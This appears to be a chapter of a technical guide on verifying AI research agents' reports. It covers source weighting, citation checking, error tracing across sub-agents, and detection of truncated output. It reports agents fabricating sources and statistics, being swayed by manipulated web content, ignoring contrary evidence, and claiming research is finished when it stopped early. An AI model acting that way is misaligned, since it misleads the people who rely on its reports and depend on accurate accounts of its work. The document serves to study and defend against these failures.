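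A model that weighed sources well would change its answer more in response to a reliable site than an unreliable one. Over nearly 670,000 trials, the correlation between the size of the change and the site's reliability was only 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with popularity was 0.07, also small but about twice as large. When the researchers compared two sites on the same question, the more reliable one produced the larger change 51% or 52% of the time, depending on the model, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

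Larger and newer models were mostly better at keeping a correct answer when they saw a wrong figure. GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers, while GPT-3.5 kept 58%. But they were no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones, and GPT-5's correlation with reliability (0.032) was lower than that of the older GPT-4o (0.06). GPT-5, the newest model tested, is now more than a year old, so an organisation should run a small version of the test on whatever model it uses.

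The models' behaviour may have been reasonable, because the researchers assigned figures to sites at random and a local newspaper is unlikely to have published anything about Angolan schools. To check this, they presented the figure to two of the models as a web search result, and the correlation stayed close to zero. Another result is more worrying for research agents. Models made the best use of outside figures on the sets of questions they could already mostly answer correctly, whereas organisations mainly want agents to find information the model lacks.

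A model can also give more weight to a source's name than to how well the source meets the request. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers, and let them search the live web. They identified the websites each model favoured by comparing results that met the same requirements, and rotated every list so that a result's position could not explain the choice. They then looked at pairs in which one result met one requirement fewer than the other, counting only the cases where the model chose exactly one of the two. When the worse result came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, the model typically chose the worse one 68% of the time. That figure fell to 2% when the sites were reversed, and was 19% when both sites were neutral.

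The researchers also swapped the site labels on otherwise identical results. In the searches for academic papers, models chose the same paper 9 to 21 percentage points more often when it had a favoured site's label. They were picking items rather than weighing evidence, and they saw only a title, a short extract and a web address. Judging by the site may be reasonable when the extract contains little information. But a research agent makes this kind of choice each time it decides which search results to open, so a preference for certain sites can keep useful papers out of the report.

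### How far instructions help

The experiments suggest that putting the evidence rule in the agent's instructions has a modest effect. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate a site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again, the correlation between the models' responses and the site's actual reliability was 0.089, compared with 0.03 overall. It stayed low because the models' ratings were only moderately accurate (a correlation of 0.41 with the outside ratings) and the models followed their own ratings only loosely (0.46). A prompt that described the task as combining old beliefs with new evidence also made models more responsive to reliability, but they then changed their answers too much and gave up more of the correct ones.

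In a shopping test by Song and colleagues, some product descriptions lacked a price, and models seemed to assume that the shops they favoured were cheap. Telling five models that the web address had nothing to do with the price changed their choices by about one percentage point at most. Telling them that the disfavoured shop was usually cheap made them choose the favoured shop's product less often, by 7 to 23 points, but this replaces one assumption with another, and someone has to know which shop the model disfavours. Adding the same price to both descriptions reduced those choices by 3 to 28 points and needed no assumption about either shop. If an extract leaves out something the decision depends on, the agent should therefore open the page and look for it.

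Instructions take almost no effort to write, so an organisation should include them, but it shouldn't assume that the agent will follow them. It is safer to have the agent record each important claim's source, the kind of source, the date of the information and where the source got it. A simple program can then flag any claim that breaks a rule, such as a legal claim that doesn't cite an official text. The program will miss entries that the agent filled in wrongly, so a second model or a person has to check some entries. None of these studies tried such a record, so its benefit is an assumption, though a fairly safe one for mechanical rules such as a date limit.

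### Two sources, or one source twice

A second source adds support only if it had some chance of disagreeing with the first. The effect is easiest to calculate in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, 1 to 1, and a source is four times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. The source multiplies the odds by 4, which gives 4 to 1, or 80%. A second source of the same quality that investigated independently multiplies them by 4 again:

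1 × 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, and 16/17 ≈ 94%

If the second source copied the first, it would have made the claim whether or not the claim was true, so it multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 80%. An agent that found five websites repeating one press release and counted each as independent would calculate odds of 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, and report 99.9% certainty when the probability should be 80%.

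Many real cases fall between full independence and pure copying. Suppose each source, when it investigates for itself, makes the claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false, which gives the factor of 4. The second source copies the first half the time and otherwise investigates for itself. Once the first has made the claim, the second will repeat it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if it is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. The second source therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, raising them from 4 to 1 to 6 to 1, or 86%, which is less than half the gain that an independent second source would give.

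The same arithmetic shows why surprising claims need more support. If a claim starts with odds of 1 to 9, or a 10% probability, one source raises it to 31% and two independent sources raise it to 64%. Requiring two sources for every claim would therefore be excessive for an unsurprising fact and too lenient for a surprising one. The factor of 4 is invented, and nobody knows the right value for a typical website, so an agent shouldn't print such percentages in its reports, but they are useful for deciding where the rule should be strict.

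Repetition easily misleads models, and can sway them more than a second source that agrees. Schuster and colleagues showed 13 models a table from a government body once and a conflicting table from a social media user twice. All 13 switched to the social media version, and their preference moved by 30 percentage points on average. When the social media table appeared only once but was attributed to two users, the models kept to the government's answer and their preference moved by only 6 points. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition weakened the effect but in most cases did not remove it. Further training of one small model, together with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect by up to 79%, but few organisations that buy a research agent can retrain it.

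Repetition can also be deliberate. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that 13 models endorsed claims from manipulated web content in 0% to 31.4% of cases. Apparent agreement among distinct sources swayed the models more than repetition of one source did.

The agent should therefore count origins instead of pages. It traces each source back to where the information came from and counts all sources with the same origin as one. Shared phrases, an identical mistake or the same unusually precise figure are signs of copying. An agent that counted pages would have found two sources for the nonexistent McKinsey report: the EY Canada study and the earlier post with the same wording. Sources can also share an origin without copying. If two ministries analyse the same survey, for example, any fault in it will affect both analyses. If the agent can't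 establish where either of two matching accounts came from, it should count them as one.

### When sources disagree

When sources seem to conflict, the agent should first compare their dates, units, definitions and scope, because many apparent conflicts arise when sources describe different things. Two lists of a company's directors may both be right if one dates from the last annual meeting and the other from this morning. Some of the confusion over Deloitte's refund came from mixing Australian and American dollars.

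If a real conflict remains, the agent traces both versions to their origins and then applies the organisation's table for that kind of claim. An official text outweighs a commentary on it, and audited accounts outweigh a news story about them. The agent should prefer the newer source only if the fact could have changed since the older one was published. For example, a blog post from this week doesn't overrule last year's census on last year's population. The agent should consider how many pages support each version only if those pages have separate origins.

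When the agent can't establish which of two conflicting versions is right, the report should give both, with their sources, and explain whether the conclusion depends on which is right. If the agent picks one anyway, the reader misses its most useful finding, that the sources disagree. The rule has to allow this explicitly, because models may not report both versions unprompted. When Schuster and colleagues added "Can't be answered" as a third option, seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 4%, although they had too little information to settle the question. Most of the seven were small, but one had 32 billion parameters and gave the option only 0.2%.

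### Correct but obscure sources

One objection to any such rule is that ranking sources by reputation shuts out people who are right but little known, and the published failures support this objection. A ranking by reputation would have put Deloitte's report far above one legal scholar who disputed it, and its Canadian plan above a local news outlet. The better sources that Anthropic's agents overlooked included personal blogs, and the models in Schuster and colleagues' test ranked individuals near the bottom. Schuster and colleagues argue that there is no perfect, context-independent ranking of sources, because lobbyists can capture institutions and marginalised people can know things the official account leaves out. The reputation a model relies on may also be little more than fame, since both their study and that of Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models respond to popularity.

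The objection is strong against using reputation as a filter. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and each obscure source supporting it multiplies those odds by only 1.5. One such source raises the probability to 60%, and three independent ones raise it to 77% (1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1). Together, the three provide nearly as much evidence as one good source, and a filter would discard all of it.

Weighting sources by reputation is easier to defend if the agent can follow leads from any source but can rely on only some sources alone to support a claim. If an unknown blogger links to a court filing, the agent opens the filing and cites that, so the blogger's reputation no longer matters. This takes extra searching, so the agent might follow up obscure sources only when their claims would change the conclusion. The rule also keeps the agent from giving content farms the same weight as reliable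 sources.

Some knowledge will still be lost. A former employee may be the only person who describes what happened inside a firm, with no document to confirm it. The report can include the account as that person's statement, but its main recommendation shouldn't depend on it, even though the account may be true. The experiments above didn't measure how often such a rule excludes a correct source. An organisation can estimate this by listing the most important sources in some past reports that proved right and counting how many the rule would have excluded.

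## Checking claims against their sources and against one another

Claim-level checking compares each claim in a report with the page it cites, then with the report's other claims. The first comparison is needed because a report can cite a reliable source for a claim the source doesn't contain. Claim-level checking takes longer than scoring a whole report against a rubric, but it gives the writing agent a specific sentence to correct.

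### Checking one claim

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) quotes a sentence from one research agent's notes. The agent wrote that PwC's American firm had announced a three-year, $1 billion investment in AI, which was roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income. The agent cited only PwC's press release.

The checker, which can be a program, a model or a person, first splits the report into claims. The PwC sentence contains at least two, the size of the investment and its share of fee income. They need separate verdicts because one can be right and the other wrong. A program that splits the text at full stops would treat them as one claim. A language model can split more finely but will overlook some claims. When Han and colleagues had models extract claims for DEER, the models found 89% to 92% of them. At that rate, five or six claims in a report containing 60 would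 go unchecked.

The checker also has to work out which citation belongs to which claim, since a single reference often covers a whole passage. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) used a program that applies a reference to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage. Han and colleagues had a model identify the earlier sentences that an uncited claim depends on, and checked the claim against those sentences' sources. The program costs less to run and gives the same result every time, but it can attribute the agent's own remarks to a source.

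Next, the checker confirms that each source exists. A program can open the links and look up books and papers in a catalogue, but a failed link doesn't prove fabrication. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues could not retrieve about 15% of the pages they tried, because they were paywalled or unavailable. A better test is to compare the cited addresses with a log of the pages the agent retrieved. Hirsch and colleagues used such a log to remove invented addresses. The log also preserved the text the agent had received, so later changes to a website did not affect the check.

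The checker then finds the passage that should support the claim. Hirsch and colleagues required their checking model to copy supporting passages word for word, and a program rejected any passage that did not match the text exactly. This prevents the checker from inventing evidence.

Sometimes the agent never saw the full page. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 compare Microsoft and Alphabet 18 times. It wrote every report from search results without opening a page, although it had a tool to do so. The checker should open the page even if the agent did not, because a search extract can leave out an important qualification. In two of the systems that Hirsch and colleagues tested, about 4% and 6% of extracts had lost necessary context.

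Once the checker has the passage, it judges whether the passage supports the whole claim, using only the source's text. PwC's press release supports the $1 billion but not the 0.5%, which came from documents the agent did not cite, including a LinkedIn post.

Grouping claims by the source they cite and checking each group together is cheaper, and in Han and colleagues' test it was also more accurate. With 20 claims in a group, F1 rose from 87 to 92 out of 100, and the cost per 1,000 claims fell from $12.84 to $3.46. At that price, checking a report with 60 claims costs about 21 cents. Giving the model only selected excerpts of each source lowered the cost to $0.95 per 1,000 claims, but F1 fell back to 87.

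Finally, the checker records, in one entry of a claim ledger, the claim, the source, the passage, the verdict and the reason for the verdict. Without the passage, anyone who doubts the verdict has to search the source again.

### Four kinds of citation error

A verdict of "unsupported" doesn't tell the writing agent what to do, because different errors need different repairs.

| Error | Example | How to find it | Repair |
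|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated source | The nonexistent book in Deloitte's Australian report | Search a catalogue or the agent's log | Remove the reference and research the claim again |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | KPMG's citation of a story about human "agents" as evidence of AI agents | Compare the claim with the passage | Find a source that supports the claim, or remove it |
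| Claim stronger than its source | "The drug prevents migraines", citing a trial in which patients had fewer of them | Compare numbers, scope and certainty | Weaken the claim |
| Claim with no citation | A sentence about Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter, from which a lead agent dropped the link | Flag factual sentences without a reference | Restore the source or find one |

When a cited source doesn't support a claim, another document the agent retrieved may support it. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, therefore check each unsupported claim again against everything the agent retrieved. If another document supports the claim, they call the error a misattribution, which a new reference will fix. If nothing supports it, they call the claim a fabrication, even when the cited page is real.

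DeepHalluBench is a set of 100 tasks selected or altered to provoke errors by research agents, so the error rates measured on it are probably higher than in ordinary use. Across the six agents tested, fabrications made up 10% to 15% of claims, and misattributions 7% to 21%. The mix varied greatly between agents. About two-thirds of the errors by Salesforce's agent were misattributions, compared with about one-third for OpenAI's. Replacing references would therefore fix most of the errors by Salesforce's agent, but only about a third of those by OpenAI's.

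Models that check reports are likely to miss many overstated claims. The prompt that Hirsch and colleagues used to judge support counts a statement as fully supported if the source supports most of its information, so a report could say "reduces costs" where its source says "may reduce costs" and still pass. The two judge models in RubricAtlas also hardly agreed on whether reports had kept their sources' qualifications. Asking the checker separate questions about numbers, dates, scope and certainty should help, but a person should compare any claim that the conclusion depends on with the wording of its source.

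### Citation recall and precision

Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that are supported by the sources they cite. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. Both measures apply to the report, whereas the recall and precision in earlier sections applied to a reviewer.

Suppose 60 claims in a report need a citation. Of these, 45 have one citation that supports them, 9 have one that doesn't, and 6 have none. Citation recall is 45/60, or 75%, and citation precision is 45/54, or 83%. An organisation should look at both, because an agent that cited one claim correctly and left the other 59 uncited would have perfect precision and a recall below 2%.

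In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to public AI search and research systems. They split each answer into statements and recorded which sources each statement cited and which sources supported it. Citation accuracy, a form of citation precision, is the share of citations in which the source supports the statement. In the researchers' illustration, 4 of 7 citations are correct, or 57%.

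The measured citation accuracy of deep research systems ranged from 40% to 80%. GPT-5's research mode had the highest, at 79%, and Perplexity's had 58%. A judge model decided whether each source supported each statement. Its verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with human verdicts in a trial of 100 cases, so small differences between systems mean little.

In May 2026, Onweller and colleagues at PwC tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the cited facts in only 39% to 77% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 77%, while its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 54%. This study and the previous one used different questions and scoring, so comparing them can't show whether agents improved in between.

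A reader who clicks a few links will usually find a relevant page and may wrongly conclude that the facts are right. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted errors in LiveResearchBench. In market analyses, GPT-5 averaged 11 invalid links, 10 irrelevant links and 44 unsupported claims per report. The last number is somewhat inflated, because a claim with several citations adds an error for each one that doesn't support it. By these counts, a program that only tested whether links worked would have found about 17% of the errors.

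Extra searching can also make citations worse. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls from 2 to 150. As the limit rose, the share of citations that supported the facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the links remained valid and relevant. GPT-5.4 had already dropped to 46% at 10 calls. Onweller and colleagues think models confuse facts from different pages as the number of pages grows. A report based on two searches may also contain fewer and simpler claims, which would make it easier to cite correctly. Either way, a long search is a reason to check citations more thoroughly.

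### How errors add up in a long report

Suppose each of a report's 60 claims has a 95% chance of being supported by its source, independently of the others. The probability that the whole report is clean is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046, or 4.6%

On average, three of the report's 60 claims will be unsupported. Each claim would need a 98.9% chance of being supported for the report to have an even chance of containing no unsupported claims. At Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 77%, about 14 claims would be unsupported, and the chance of a report with none would be about one in 6.5 million.

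In practice, errors aren't independent, because an agent that misreads one page may get several claims wrong. If the 60 claims came in 12 groups of five that were always right or wrong together, the chance of a report with no unsupported claims would be 0.95¹², or 54%. Reports would still average three unsupported claims, but the errors would be concentrated in fewer reports.

Checking every claim helps considerably. Suppose the claims are independent, the checker finds 80% of the unsupported ones, and every repair works. The error rate per claim then falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance that a report has no unsupported claims rises from 4.6% to 55%. Nearly half of the reports would still contain at least one unsupported claim.

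### Tracing an error to the agent that introduced it

In a system with several agents, the agent that wrote a faulty sentence may have copied the fault from another. Hirsch and colleagues developed a way to find where a fault began and applied it to three leading open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. They used 20 research questions and recorded what each agent received and wrote.

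The basic test uses a judge model, GPT-5 mini, to compare a single sentence written by one agent with that agent's inputs, which the test treats as correct.

1. It looks for passages in the inputs that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
2. It removes any passages that had no citation. If the remaining passages no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
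3. It looks for citations attached to the sentence. If there are none, the error is uncited output.
4. It keeps only the passages whose sources the sentence cites. If those don't fully support the sentence, the citations are insufficient, as in the PwC example.

The researchers trace an error by starting with a sentence in the final report that its citations don't support. They first test the lead agent, which wrote the sentence. If the lead agent made a mistake, the trace ends there. If it passed on its inputs faithfully, they repeat the test on the sub-agent that supplied the supporting passage, and continue until they find a mistake or reach an original web page.

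In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the lead agent. Of the lead agent's errors, 30% were hallucinations and the rest were citation errors. In MS-Agent, 52.6% of errors began with the lead agent and the rest with a sub-agent that drafts chapters. In TrajectoryKit, all errors began with the lead agent, and 95% of them were hallucinations, often invented statistics attached to real sources. TrajectoryKit uses one small model for every role, so Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the model's ability affects the kind of error more than the arrangement of agents does. They did not test this by swapping models.

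Despite the 84.7% figure, the AI-Q sub-agents that write research notes made mistakes in 71% of the sentences sampled, compared with 31% for the lead agent. Many of the sub-agents' mistakes never reach the final report, because the lead agent doesn't use every note. The trace also works backwards and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a sub-agent invents a fact and the lead agent then drops its citation, the trace attributes the error only to the lead agent. An organisation that fixed only the lead agent might then find more errors coming from the sub-agents.

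Agents that extracted information from a single document or summarised it made the fewest mistakes, with errors in between 1% and 15% of their output. When AI-Q's search component summarised several documents together, 62% of its sentences contained a mistake. Hirsch and colleagues therefore tried giving AI-Q's lead agent the original extracts instead of the sub-agents' notes. In a separate trial, they kept the notes and added one sentence to the lead agent's instructions, telling it not to use information without citations. They ran both versions on 50 questions.

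| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Instruction about citations | 69.6% | 91.0% |

Neither change noticeably affected report quality, as scored by a separate benchmark. But the standard errors, which measure how much a result might vary by chance, were 3 to 4 points for recall and 2 to 3 for precision, so a 5-point gain in recall is about as large as the uncertainty in the comparison. Using the same questions each time makes that uncertainty somewhat smaller, and the rise in precision from using extracts is more convincing. Both changes are easy enough to try, but an organisation should measure the effect on its own reports.

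After the added instruction, the lead agent's share of errors fell from 84.7% to 77.0%, while the note-writing sub-agents' share rose from 14.8% to 23.0%. This could mean that the lead agent's mistakes had been hiding some of the sub-agents' mistakes, but the sub-agents' share would also rise if the lead agent simply made fewer mistakes.

The tracing method isn't precise enough to settle individual cases. Its labels matched human labels for 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q. It also needs a record of each agent's inputs and outputs, so an organisation that buys a research agent can't use it unless the vendor supplies those records.

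### Evidence the agent found but ignored

A report can cite every claim correctly and still mislead if the agent ignored contrary evidence it had retrieved. Zhan and colleagues looked for this by comparing the passages each agent found with the passages that supported its claims. Agents used far fewer passages from later searches, even when those results were more relevant to the question. Agents may settle on their first findings, or they may need less new evidence once they have answered most of the question.

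Early errors can also lead to others. For Gemini and OpenAI's agent, more than 57% of the errors that led to later ones occurred in the first third of the run. Checking the first findings before the agent builds on them therefore makes more sense than leaving all checking until the report is finished.

Zhan and colleagues also concluded that agents favour evidence they meet repeatedly. They grouped the retrieved passages by similar content. Among the groups most relevant to the question, agents ignored 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones. Part of this gap may come from counting a group as used if the agent used any passage in it. An agent with a 5% chance of using each passage, whatever its content, would ignore 86% of groups of three passages but only 60% of groups of ten.

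The finding does fit the earlier evidence that repetition sways models, so the effect is worth guarding against. One option is to give a second agent the draft and the unused passages, especially those from late searches or with no near-duplicates, and ask which passages contradict the draft. None of these studies tested this, but it looks for contrary evidence that the draft left out, which checking the draft's citations can't reveal.

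### Contradictions within a report

Two claims can each match their source and still contradict each other. Code can find some contradictions, but a reader usually has to decide what they mean.

| Contradiction | What code can detect | What needs a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Figures that differ between sections | Two values for the same company, measure and period, or a total that doesn't add up | Whether both passages describe the same thing |
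| Mismatched units or dates | Australian dollars compared with American dollars, or 2023 with 2025 | What a source meant when it omits the unit or date |
| A summary that departs from the body | A number in the summary that isn't in the body | Whether the summary drops a qualification or changes the conclusion |
| Sub-agents that disagree | Different values for the same item in their findings | Which value is right, or whether to report both |

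Even papers about checking reports contain such mismatches. DeepTRACE's results table gives Gemini a citation accuracy of 50.3% and rates it "borderline", but the discussion gives 40.3% and calls it "problematic". Code could flag the two numbers, but finding out which is right would require the original data.

When a paper gives conflicting figures, a calculation can sometimes show which are correct. LiveResearchBench reports average scores for the two best systems as 73.6 and 72.7 in its text, but as 73.7 and 73.1 in its table. Averaging the four scores that the table lists for each system confirms the table's figures.

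Finding other contradictions requires understanding what the words mean. DeepTRACE defines a measure called "uncited sources", but its formula divides the number of cited sources by the number listed. In the paper's example, the answer cites all five sources and the result is given as 0 out of 5, although the formula would give 5 out of 5. An automated check would not catch this, because the formula is a valid calculation, but a reader who knows what "uncited" means can see that it measures the opposite.

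A model can extract each claim's subject, measure, value, unit and date, and a program can then compare the entries to find figures that differ. A report with 60 claims has 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 possible pairs. If the model first sorts the claims by subject and they fall into 12 groups of five, only 120 pairs remain. The program should convert units before comparing and allow for rounding, or it will flag "$1.6 million" and "$1,590,000" as a contradiction. The program will miss a conflict between claims that the model sorted into different groups, for example because one used a company's old name.

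The checker can check each claim in the report's summary against the body. A number that appears only in the summary is easy to find. But if the body concludes that an oil producer's advantage will last only while prices stay high, and the summary drops that condition, every number would match and the client would still get different advice. A person should therefore read the summary and the conclusion side by side.

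Judge models can check for conflicts that involve no numbers, but in LiveResearchBench their ratings agreed least with people's on contradictions. Their consistency scores were highest for ordinary single agents with web search, which averaged about 70 out of 100, compared with 66 for multi-agent systems and 63 for single agents built for deep research. Report length is a likelier explanation for the ordinary single agents' lead than the one Wang and colleagues give, which is the lack of hand-offs between agents. Single agents built for deep research have no hand-offs either, but several of them write very long reports, and the scoring deducts points for each contradiction found.

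A consistent report can also hide a disagreement between sub-agents. If one finds 11 directors on a company's board and another finds 12, the lead agent may choose one number without mentioning the other, and the final report will contain no contradiction for a checker to find. Sub-agents should therefore return important facts in a fixed format, with separate fields for the value, unit, date and source. A program can compare these before the lead agent writes the report. It can then send the lead agent any conflict with both sources attached, so that the organisation's rule for sources that disagree can be applied.

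## Checking that the output is whole and the research finished

A report can be missing a third of its content even if every claim in it matches its source. A limit or a fault may have interrupted the work, or the agent may have stopped early and said it had finished. A program can detect most interruptions, but to detect an early stop, the organisation first has to decide what finished research would contain.

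### How an output limit cuts a reply short

Truncation occurs when a limit cuts off an output or an input before its natural end. The most familiar limit is the maximum number of tokens a model may write in one reply, which the agent's builder sets. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) measured the effect of this limit by having a small model, Qwen3-8B, answer 1,319 school mathematics problems, changing only the limit between runs.

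| Limit (tokens) | Replies that hit the limit | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.9% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.2% |

Someone who saw only the score at the 256-token limit might conclude that the model was bad at mathematics. But a reply that is cut off can still contain the right answer. Only 40.8% of replies reached their natural end at that limit, yet 51.6% were correct, so at least a tenth of all replies gave the right answer before they were cut off. A research report that is cut off is more likely to lose something essential, because its recommendations and references usually come last.

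Verma advises running a set of trial tasks and raising the token limit on replies until almost no reply reaches it and the score levels off. A limit of 512 tokens was nearly enough for school mathematics, but a report of several pages needs thousands, so each organisation has to repeat the trial with its own model and briefs. It should also log the limit, the typical and longest reply lengths, the share of replies that reach the limit and the conditions that end a reply. A rise in that share is an early sign that reports are becoming too long for the limit.

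Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning can count towards the same token limit as the answer. When Verma turned reasoning on and kept the limit at 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B used an average of 256 tokens on reasoning and none on the answer. A limit that is too low can therefore produce an empty reply as well as a cut-off one.

### The stop reason

A model's API usually returns a stop reason with each reply, a short code for why the model stopped writing. The codes' names vary between vendors, but they typically distinguish a natural end, a reply that hit the token limit, one that a safety filter blocked, and a pause while the model waits for a tool. Lee and Kang (2026) collected about 37,600 replies from nine models for *LatentMD*, a study of formatting errors. Before calculating any rates, they used the stop reason to exclude every reply that had hit the token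 limit.

A research system should check the stop code after every call, including calls to sub-agents and reviewers, and should not pass on a reply that hit the length limit as if it were complete. It can raise the limit and generate the reply again, or have the agent write the report one section at a time. Asking the model to continue from where it stopped uses fewer tokens, but the model may repeat or skip text where the two parts meet.

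The stop reason covers only one reply. If a model writes four of ten planned sections and then stops without being cut off, the stop reason will still be the code for a natural end. The code also can't show damage that happens after the reply arrives. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (Žatuchin, 2026) describes one set of answers in which the stored replies from Gemini 3 Flash had a median length of 104 characters, compared with 1,894 for GPT-5.2, and attributes this to a storage defect. Checks should therefore run on the stored report, in the form the reader will receive.

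### Tests for text without a stop reason

An organisation that buys a finished research product often gets the text without a stop reason. Žatuchin had a similar problem with 6,475 stored answers to questions about brands and companies, which five AI systems had produced between December 2025 and February 2026. Žatuchin therefore checked the last character of each answer, ignoring any spaces and formatting marks at the end. An answer counted as complete if that character was an emoji or a mark that ends a sentence, table row, quotation or bracket.

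By this test, 1,107 of the 5,028 answers (22%) in Žatuchin's main analysis were incomplete, and 1,065 of those came from Gemini 3 Flash. In the largest group of questions, where all three models had a limit of 1,024 tokens, 83.1% of Gemini's answers stopped too soon, compared with 2.2% of GPT-5.2's and 0.5% of Perplexity's. A limit that works for one model can leave most of another's answers incomplete, so an organisation should check the limit again whenever it changes models.

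The test is only approximate. Žatuchin also tried a stricter version, which counts an answer as incomplete if it ends with a colon or a closing formatting mark. In the largest group, this raised the share of Gemini's answers counted as incomplete only slightly, from 83.1% to 88.2%. For questions about Christmas gifts, the share rose from 9.2% to 39.4%. Most of the extra cases could be complete answers that end in bold type, or they could be answers that were cut off and that the looser version missed. Someone has to read a sample to find out.

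Several cheap tests with different weaknesses are better than one.

| Test | What it finds | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The last character closes a sentence | Most cuts in mid-sentence | Misses a cut between sentences, and wrongly flags a report that ends with a web address |
| Every planned section is present and has text | Missing sections | Misses a section that is only half written |
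| Every reference number in the text has an entry in the list | A lost or shortened reference list | Doesn't test whether the entry is the right one |
| The report ends with a fixed closing line | Any cut before the end | Misses gaps in the middle, and fails if the agent forgets the line |
| Every bracket and code block closes | A cut inside a block | Models also leave blocks open in complete text |

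If a report's sentences average 25 tokens, a cut at a random point will fall at the end of a sentence about one time in 25, and the first test will miss it. Checking for the closing line would catch these cases. Running the first test on each section and each sub-agent's summary, as well as the whole report, helps to find cuts hidden by text that someone added later.

The last test in the table needs care. Lee and Kang found that models often mismatched the opening and closing marks of code blocks in Markdown, a plain-text format that uses the same row of marks for both, even in replies that had not hit the limit. In the main part of the benchmark, 38.0% of these untruncated replies had the right content but faulty block boundaries. Many of the prompts asked for one block inside another, so ordinary reports should have fewer such errors. The models made far fewer of these errors in JSON,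 a data format with different opening and closing brackets, so an unclosed bracket in a sub-agent's JSON output is better evidence that the output was cut off.

### Partial pages, lost results and empty replies

Limits also apply to how much an agent can read. A tool for opening web pages may return only the first part of a long document, and the agent may never learn that there was more. If the tool had returned only the first 50 pages of Deloitte's 526-page health workforce plan, an agent could have summarised those pages accurately but stated that the plan gave no cost estimates. Claims that a source doesn't mention something are especially risky because they are reliable only if the agent has read the whole source.

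The tool should record the length of each document and how much of it reached the model, and insert a visible note wherever it leaves text out. A program can then flag any claim that something is absent if the claim relies on a partly read document. It can also flag sources that the agent has read only as search extracts, as Sharma and Suchdev's agent did.

Lost results are harder to notice because there is nothing to inspect. In Žatuchin's collection, 136 replies from GPT-5.2 were empty and had no error flag. An earlier version of the analysis mistook these failures for answers that named no brand. The empty replies came from only 43 of the 250 prompts. When GPT-5.2 did answer those prompts, its median answer was 4,104 characters long, compared with 2,654 for the other prompts. Žatuchin links the empty replies to the 1,024-token limit. On 13 prompts, all five attempts came back empty, so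 simply trying again would not have helped.

A faulty checking program can also lose results. Žatuchin's earlier program tested whether each file had the expected format and silently skipped 72 that did not. This removed all 360 answers from the part of the study in which the systems had searched the web.

A program can detect all these losses by comparing what arrived with what should have arrived. Before the sub-agents start, the lead agent records how many there will be and which items each one must return. If a sub-agent was responsible for twelve companies and returns nine, the program lists the missing three. Each item needs a result, an error, or a statement that the sub-agent found nothing, with the searches it tried. An empty field should count as an error, because otherwise the lead agent may read it as "nothing found".

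### A missing verdict is not a pass

Reviews can go missing in the same way as research results, with worse consequences. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had one model solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems and other models accept or reject each solution. In an initial run, the service provider's limit on tokens per minute cut off 29% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews. The program received empty text instead and counted it as an acceptance.

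Tanveer noticed the fault from the share of unusable reviews, shortened the material sent to the reviewers and regenerated every review. Even then, 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews contained no readable verdict. Tanveer flagged these reviews but counted them as acceptances. The published results, in which this reviewer improved the final answers, therefore include some solutions it never effectively reviewed.

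Suppose a reviewer finds 80% of faulty reports when it returns a verdict. If 29% of its verdicts go missing at random and the program counts them as passes, the system will find only 0.71 × 0.80, or 57%, of the faulty reports. The acceptance rate will also rise, which a manager could mistake for an improvement in the agent's work. The effect may be worse in practice, because token limits tend to affect the longest reports, which have the most claims that could be wrong.

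A missing verdict must therefore never count as a pass. The program should require the reviewer to put "accept" or "reject" in a fixed field, and should record anything else as "no verdict". Nor should it treat a missing verdict as a rejection, because the writing agent would get the report back without a critique and might change something that was right. The program should hold the report, fix the likely cause and ask the reviewer again. After two failed attempts, a person should review the report.

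Cutting text to stay within the limit can remove what the reviewer needs to check. Tanveer showed the reviewers only the last 2,000 characters of a long solution, with a note that earlier steps were missing. That may be enough for a mathematical answer, but the last 2,000 characters of a research report could be all references. It is better to send the reviewer one section at a time or pay for a higher limit.

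### What counts as false completion

An agent that nothing has cut short may still stop too soon. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, define this precisely for tasks with a target number of items, N. A verifier outside the agent checks each item the agent submits, and the valid count is the number of different items that pass:

valid count = number of distinct submitted items that the verifier accepts

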